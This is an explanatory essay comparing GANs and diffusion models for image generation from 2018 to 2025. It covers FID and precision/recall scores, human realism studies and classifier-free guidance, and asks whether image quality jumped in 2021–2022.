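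Some of the improvement in FID may not be visible. StyleGAN-XL's discriminators relied on networks trained on the same ImageNet classification task as the classifier behind FID, so the generator could have learned to match the features such classifiers use without making equally convincing pictures. In one of the paper's tests, using a second pretrained network trained on ImageNet's labels gave a better FID (16.16) than using the same architecture trained without labels (18.53). This is consistent with that explanation, but the labels may simply have produced better features.

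### A limit of GANs, or a lack of effort?

GANs may have stayed narrow because the adversarial game doesn't suit varied data. They are prone to mode dropping, and they produce more ghosts as the number of separate subjects grows. BigGAN's training on ImageNet usually collapsed eventually, so its researchers had to stop early and use a version saved before the collapse.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has experimented extensively with GANs, argues the opposite in the essay *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. Branwen's main evidence is a little-noticed experiment in the BigGAN paper. Brock and colleagues also trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million photographs, and training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. Branwen concludes that more data made GANs easier to train, and that researchers moved to diffusion models without showing that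 GANs scaled worse.

Branwen's experiments were also among those that had suggested StyleGAN was fundamentally limited on varied images. The two positions are compatible, because StyleGAN's design could be a poor choice for varied data even if GANs in general are not.

Two GANs from 2023 tested whether the gains extended to generating images from text. StyleGAN-T, by Sauer, Karras and colleagues, built on StyleGAN-XL and improved greatly on earlier text-to-image GANs. It produced an image in about a tenth of a second, because a GAN needs only one pass through its network. GigaGAN, by Minguk Kang and colleagues, had about a billion weights, compared with 30 million in StyleGAN2's generator, and was trained on billions of captioned images from the web. Its FID on a standard set of captions was lower than DALL-E 2's.

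GigaGAN showed that a GAN could cover an open domain and follow written descriptions. But simply enlarging StyleGAN made training unstable, so Kang and colleagues had to redesign both the generator and the discriminator. They also said that their images did not yet look as good as DALL-E 2's, even though GigaGAN had a better FID.

The argument that GANs fell behind through neglect is therefore stronger for their range of subjects than for image quality. Between BigGAN in 2018 and GigaGAN in 2023, the best-known GAN research focused on portraits and other narrow subjects, and few groups trained GANs on close to 300 million images. We can't tell from that record how good an open-domain GAN from a large laboratory would have been in 2021. A fair test would give a GAN and a diffusion model the same images and computing budget, which neither of the 2023 papers did. GAN research has continued on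 a smaller scale. In 2025, a simplified GAN by Huang and colleagues outscored StyleGAN2 on faces, but they trained it on ImageNet at no more than 64×64 pixels.

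## With the subject held fixed, did image quality jump in 2021 and 2022?

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups trained diffusion models on the single-subject collections that Nvidia had used for StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, so the two kinds of model can be compared on the same subjects. By FID, diffusion models were well behind the best GANs in 2020. In 2021 they were ahead on some subjects but still behind on faces. Human viewers found the two about equally convincing on faces and preferred diffusion on bedrooms. The biggest change came in pictures of mixed subjects, where quality is hard to separate from range and control.

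### How a diffusion model makes an image

Diffusion models date from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that they knew of no earlier demonstration that such models could make high-quality images. Their model, DDPM, learns to undo noise. In training, the program takes a photograph $x_0$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000 and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

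$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when hardly any of the photograph remains. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of the prediction. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25 and the noise is −0.4. The noisy value is $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.866 \times 0.4$, or about 0.05. If the network predicts −0.3, the loss for that pixel is 0.01.

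To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the 1,000 steps. At each step it removes a little of the noise the network predicts and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Large features appear first and details last.

Squared error produced blurred heads in Goodfellow's video example because the model had to make a single prediction. A diffusion model's first predictions are blurry too, but each one changes the picture only slightly, and the early steps determine which picture it will be before the later steps add fine detail. Diffusion models also have no second network to keep in balance, which removes most of the training problems of GANs. They are slower at making images, though. DDPM needed 300 seconds to make 128 images at 256×256 on hardware comparable to eight V100 GPUs, while a GAN needs one pass through its network.

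### Scores on single subjects

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, improved the diffusion model's network and called the result ADM. They added more attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. They also borrowed parts from GANs, including BigGAN's way of enlarging and shrinking images and a scale-and-shift operation much like the one that applies StyleGAN's styles.

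Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran diffusion on compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder compresses a 256×256 image to a grid of, for example, 64×64 positions, diffusion runs on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. For bedroom images, their model had half as many weights as ADM and took a quarter of the computing to train.

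All the FID scores below are for 256×256 images.

| Subject | Best Nvidia GAN by 2019 | DDPM (June 2020) | ADM (May 2021) | Latent diffusion (December 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 3.78 | – | – | 4.98 |
| Bedrooms | 2.35 (StyleGAN) | 4.89 | 1.90 | 2.95 |
| Churches | 3.86 | 7.89 | – | 4.02 |
| Cats | 7.25 | 17.1 | 5.57 | – |
| Horses | 3.84 | – | 2.57 | – |

The GAN scores are StyleGAN2's except for bedrooms, where Nvidia's StyleGAN2 paper gave none. The score for faces is the one Huang and colleagues list, because the 2.84 in Nvidia's paper was for images with sixteen times as many pixels. Dhariwal and Nichol recalculated the older models' scores on bedrooms, cats and horses with a single program, so StyleGAN2's scores on cats and horses differ slightly from Nvidia's.

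DDPM was worse than the GANs wherever they can be compared, and about twice as bad on bedrooms, churches and cats. Ho and colleagues described its quality as similar to progressive growing, a method then nearly three years old. ADM was better than the GANs on all three subjects Dhariwal and Nichol tried, by 19% on bedrooms, 23% on cats and 33% on horses. Latent diffusion was about level with StyleGAN2 on churches, but worse on bedrooms by about a quarter and on faces by about a third.

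ADM beat the earlier trend on only one of the three subjects, horses. On cats it was on trend, since its improvement over StyleGAN2 equals about 1.3 years of progress at the rate between StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, and it came 1.4 years later. On horses, where the GANs had improved slowly, ADM was about two years ahead. On bedrooms it was about two years behind, because FID had dropped from 8.34 to 2.65 in the fourteen months before StyleGAN and then took another 29 months to fall by a fifth. Each trend rests on only two points, but they don't show the sharp drop that would count against the claim about 2022.

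ADM also had higher precision and recall than the GANs on all three subjects. On cats, precision rose from 0.58 to 0.63 and recall from 0.43 to 0.52, so the lower FID did not come from variety alone.

GANs also kept improving. In Rombach and colleagues' table, Projected GAN, a 2021 model, had an FID of 3.08 on faces, 1.52 on bedrooms and 1.59 on churches. All three were better than latent diffusion's, and the bedroom score was also better than ADM's. But Projected GAN's discriminator used features from a pretrained image-recognition network, as StyleGAN-XL's later did, so its FID may overstate its image quality. Its recall on bedrooms was 0.34, compared with 0.51 for ADM.

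### What viewers preferred

If FID favours GANs, these scores could hide a jump in quality. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested this on 41 generators of several kinds. More than 1,000 paid participants gave about 207,000 answers, each judging whether a single picture was real or fake. The pictures were either generated or taken from the model's training photographs. The design followed Zhou and colleagues' test, with some changes to improve the quality of the answers. Each generator was trained on only one collection of images.

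Participants misjudged significantly more images from diffusion models than from GANs on bedrooms, ImageNet and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. There was no significant difference on FFHQ faces.

The bedroom result is the most informative about 2022 because it holds a narrow subject fixed. It compares three diffusion models (DDPM, an improved version of it, and ADM) with three GANs (StyleGAN and two versions of Projected GAN). The GANs had the better average FID, about 2.2 against 4.0 by Stein and colleagues' own calculation, but participants took more of the diffusion models' bedrooms for photographs. FID therefore understated how good the diffusion models were. Fidelity on a single subject improved somewhat, but the comparison pools models from 2018 to 2022, so it can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

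The ImageNet comparison was less fair to the GANs. Stein and colleagues switched off truncation for every GAN but left guidance on for the diffusion models. Both techniques give up variety for better individual images. Truncation had made StyleGAN's faces harder to identify as fake in Zhou and colleagues' test, so the GANs might have done better with truncation on ImageNet. The bedroom models used neither technique.

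The result on faces has a different weakness. It compares six GANs with a single diffusion model, latent diffusion. Stein and colleagues also did not reproduce that model's published FID of 4.98. Images they generated with the published network scored 8.11, and they received no reply when they wrote to ask why. Although 8.11 was worse than the FIDs of all six GANs, participants did not find the diffusion model's faces significantly less real than the GANs' faces.

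In the same calculations, StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation scored 5.30 on FFHQ instead of the published 4.30, only because the two groups shrank the photographs to 256×256 by different methods. A one-point gap between two papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the generators.

Stein and colleagues blamed FID's classifier for much of the mismatch with human judgment. They mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the score. On FFHQ these parts were typically not on the person's face, and on bedrooms the score depended on one object in the room. When they replaced the classifier with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, the distance matched participants' judgments much better. They also checked whether the models were copying photographs, which would make any picture look real. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on faces,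 bedrooms or ImageNet, although they found some close reconstructions on bedrooms and ImageNet.

By contrast, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), which also used human judgment, rated StyleGAN-XL about equal to a diffusion model called DiT, although DiT had four times as many weights.

### One network for any subject

The text-to-image systems of 2021 and 2022 could attempt scenes that no narrow GAN could produce at any level of quality, such as "a red teapot on a snowy railway platform at dusk, with a heron standing behind it". A StyleGAN2 trained on faces turns every latent code into a face, and retraining it for this scene would take thousands of photographs of herons behind teapots on railway platforms. BigGAN has a category for teapots, but no input for the colour, the place or the bird. Dhariwal and Nichol note that by 2021 people had begun to search a GAN's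 latent codes for the image that best fitted a caption. That search can find only images the generator can make, so with a face generator it might find an older woman in a red hat, but not a teapot.

Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model handles the prompt as follows:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word.
2. The program fills the compressed grid with random noise.
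3. At every denoising step, each position in the grid compares itself with all the words and takes in a weighted average of what they carry.
4. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into an image.

The comparison in step 3 is called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the positions in the image, $K$ and $V$ come from the words, and $d$ is a fixed scaling number. The softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If a position scores 2 against "heron" and 0 against "teapot", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the network takes most of its information from "heron" at that position. Other positions can attend to "snowy" or "red" during the same step.

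The model had 1.45 billion weights and trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. It can learn about herons, teapots and snow from different pictures, so it does not need a photograph of this exact scene. It is less certain to put the heron behind the teapot. DALL-E 2 had trouble keeping two characters' traits separate.

Five systems brought this ability to public attention within about a year and a half:

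- DALL-E (OpenAI, January 2021) was not a diffusion model. It turned images into sequences of codes and predicted them one after another from the caption, much as a language model predicts words.
- GLIDE (OpenAI, December 2021) used diffusion steered by text.
- DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) also used diffusion and was the first of these systems to cause wide public excitement.
- Imagen (Google, May 2022) was a diffusion model too.
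- Stable Diffusion (August 2022) is a variant of latent diffusion, as *BGDB* (2024), a paper on diffusion networks, describes it. Its developers released the trained network, so people could run it on their own computers.

### Guidance

A diffusion model with a text input can still follow the prompt loosely. Dhariwal and Nichol had faced the same problem when specifying a category instead of a prompt. They trained a separate classifier to recognise subjects in noisy images and used it to push each denoising step towards the chosen subject. They tried this with Pembroke Welsh corgis on an otherwise unsteered model. The images were unconvincing at normal strength, but a push ten times as strong produced convincing corgis and lowered FID from 33.0 to 12.0.

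*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removed the need for the classifier. During training, the program leaves out the label or caption for a random share of the images, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. When generating, the network makes both guesses and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\bigr)$$

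Here $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the guess without the caption $c$, $\epsilon(x_t, c)$ is the guess with it, and $s$ is the guidance strength. If the guesses for one pixel are 0.2 and 0.3, a strength of 1 gives 0.3, which is ordinary generation from a caption. A strength of 3 gives 0.5, which is three times as far from the guess without the caption.

Guidance makes the image match the caption better and look better. Rombach and colleagues scored their models on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, without guidance and with guidance at a strength of 1.5.

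| Task | FID without guidance | FID with guidance | Inception Score without | Inception Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 10.56 | 3.60 | 103.5 | 247.7 |
| COCO captions | 23.31 | 12.63 | 20.0 | 30.3 |

FID fell by 66% on ImageNet and 46% on the captions. Both falls are larger than the 35% between StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 on faces, and they came from a change in how the program uses the network when it generates images. The images also became less varied. On ImageNet, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.48, while precision rose from 0.71 to 0.87. *Generative Models* (2026) adds that in practice the method gives significantly better images than guidance by a classifier.

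Strong guidance can also improve individual images while making FID much worse. Stein and colleagues tested DiT at guidance strengths of 1.5 and 4. The stronger setting raised FID from 2.80 to 17.24 because the images within each category became more alike, but participants mistook more of them for photographs.

### The case that quality jumped too

In October 2022 the machine learning blogger Alex Irpan wrote that the jump in image generation looked discontinuous to him. GANs had dominated for years, and the advance came from an entirely different method. He thought classifier-free guidance was what made it possible. Considerable evidence supports his view.

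For varied scenes, FID did fall steeply. On COCO captions, Rombach and colleagues list two 2021 models with similar scores: 27.10 for CogView, an autoregressive model like DALL-E, and 26.94 for LAFITE, a GAN. GLIDE scored 12.24 at the end of that year, and Make-A-Scene scored 11.84 a few months later. FID halved in under a year, a faster improvement than Nvidia ever achieved on FFHQ.

Most of that fall seems to come from guidance. Latent diffusion without it scored 23.31, only 14% better than CogView, and Make-A-Scene, an autoregressive model that used guidance, got the best score in the list. The systems also differed in size and training data, so this is only a rough estimate of guidance's share. But if it is roughly right, it strengthens Irpan's point, because one simple technique that any laboratory could copy brings more sudden progress than a series of larger networks.

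Guidance also ties quality to control, because it needs a description of the picture, and that description improves the picture. A label helps even without guidance. ADM's FID on ImageNet at 256×256 was 26.21 without category labels and 10.94 with them. The label keeps the network from blending categories, such as a heron and a bus. Fidelity therefore can't be sharply separated from range and control in these systems, and some of the 2022 gain in realism came from the gain in control.

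Fidelity also covers more in an open domain. A portrait generator never has to get a bird's legs right or place a teapot's shadow on snow. BigGAN could make a good dog but not quite a butterfly, and in 2020 no network made convincing pictures of arbitrary scenes. For someone who wanted such pictures, realism arrived all at once, even though generated faces had looked realistic since 2019.

The jump looks smaller on ImageNet, which has mixed subjects and a longer record. At 128×128 pixels, BigGAN cut the best FID by 60% in 2018. A deeper version scored 6.02, and ADM with guidance reached 2.97 in 2021, 51% lower after about two and a half years. At 512×512, FID fell from 8.43 to 3.85. These gains are large, but not faster than earlier GAN gains. Dhariwal and Nichol thought samples from their guided model and from BigGAN looked about equally good and differed mainly in variety. Their model produced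 close-ups of ostrich heads and showed cheeseburgers from several angles, which BigGAN did not.

The new systems also used GAN techniques. Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder partly against a discriminator that scores small patches of the image, because squared error alone gives blurry results. The autoencoder's decoder produces the final pixels of a latent diffusion model, so some of the image's sharpness comes from adversarial training.

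Irpan's account also fits a field-wide shift better than a lead by one project. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen followed DALL-E 2 within months. He attributed this to people working on the same problem and finding the same ideas at about the same time.

### How much room was left on faces

Generated portraits still had plenty of room to improve after 2019, as measured by FID. On FFHQ at 256×256, StyleGAN2 scores 3.78, while later GANs reported 2.81 (StyleSwin), 2.19 (StyleGAN-XL) and 2.05 (StyleNAT, 46% lower than StyleGAN2). R3GAN, a simplified GAN that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, scored 27% lower than StyleGAN2 without larger networks.

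Viewers would probably not notice an improvement. In Stein and colleagues' test on faces, participants found no significant difference between the GANs, the diffusion model and a transformer model, although their recalculated FIDs ranged from about 2 for the best GAN to about 9 for the transformer. Only a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, did significantly worse, and its FID was about 35. Viewers in Lago and colleagues' test had already judged StyleGAN2's faces real more often than photographs, so being mistaken for a photograph could not show that a later generator was better.

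Variety had more room to improve. Karras and colleagues had measured a recall, which reflects variety, of only 0.49 for StyleGAN2 at full size. Latent diffusion's recall was about the same at 256×256, at 0.50, compared with 0.46 for the original StyleGAN. On portraits, the kind of generator behind the 2022 systems had increased variety only slightly by the end of 2021.
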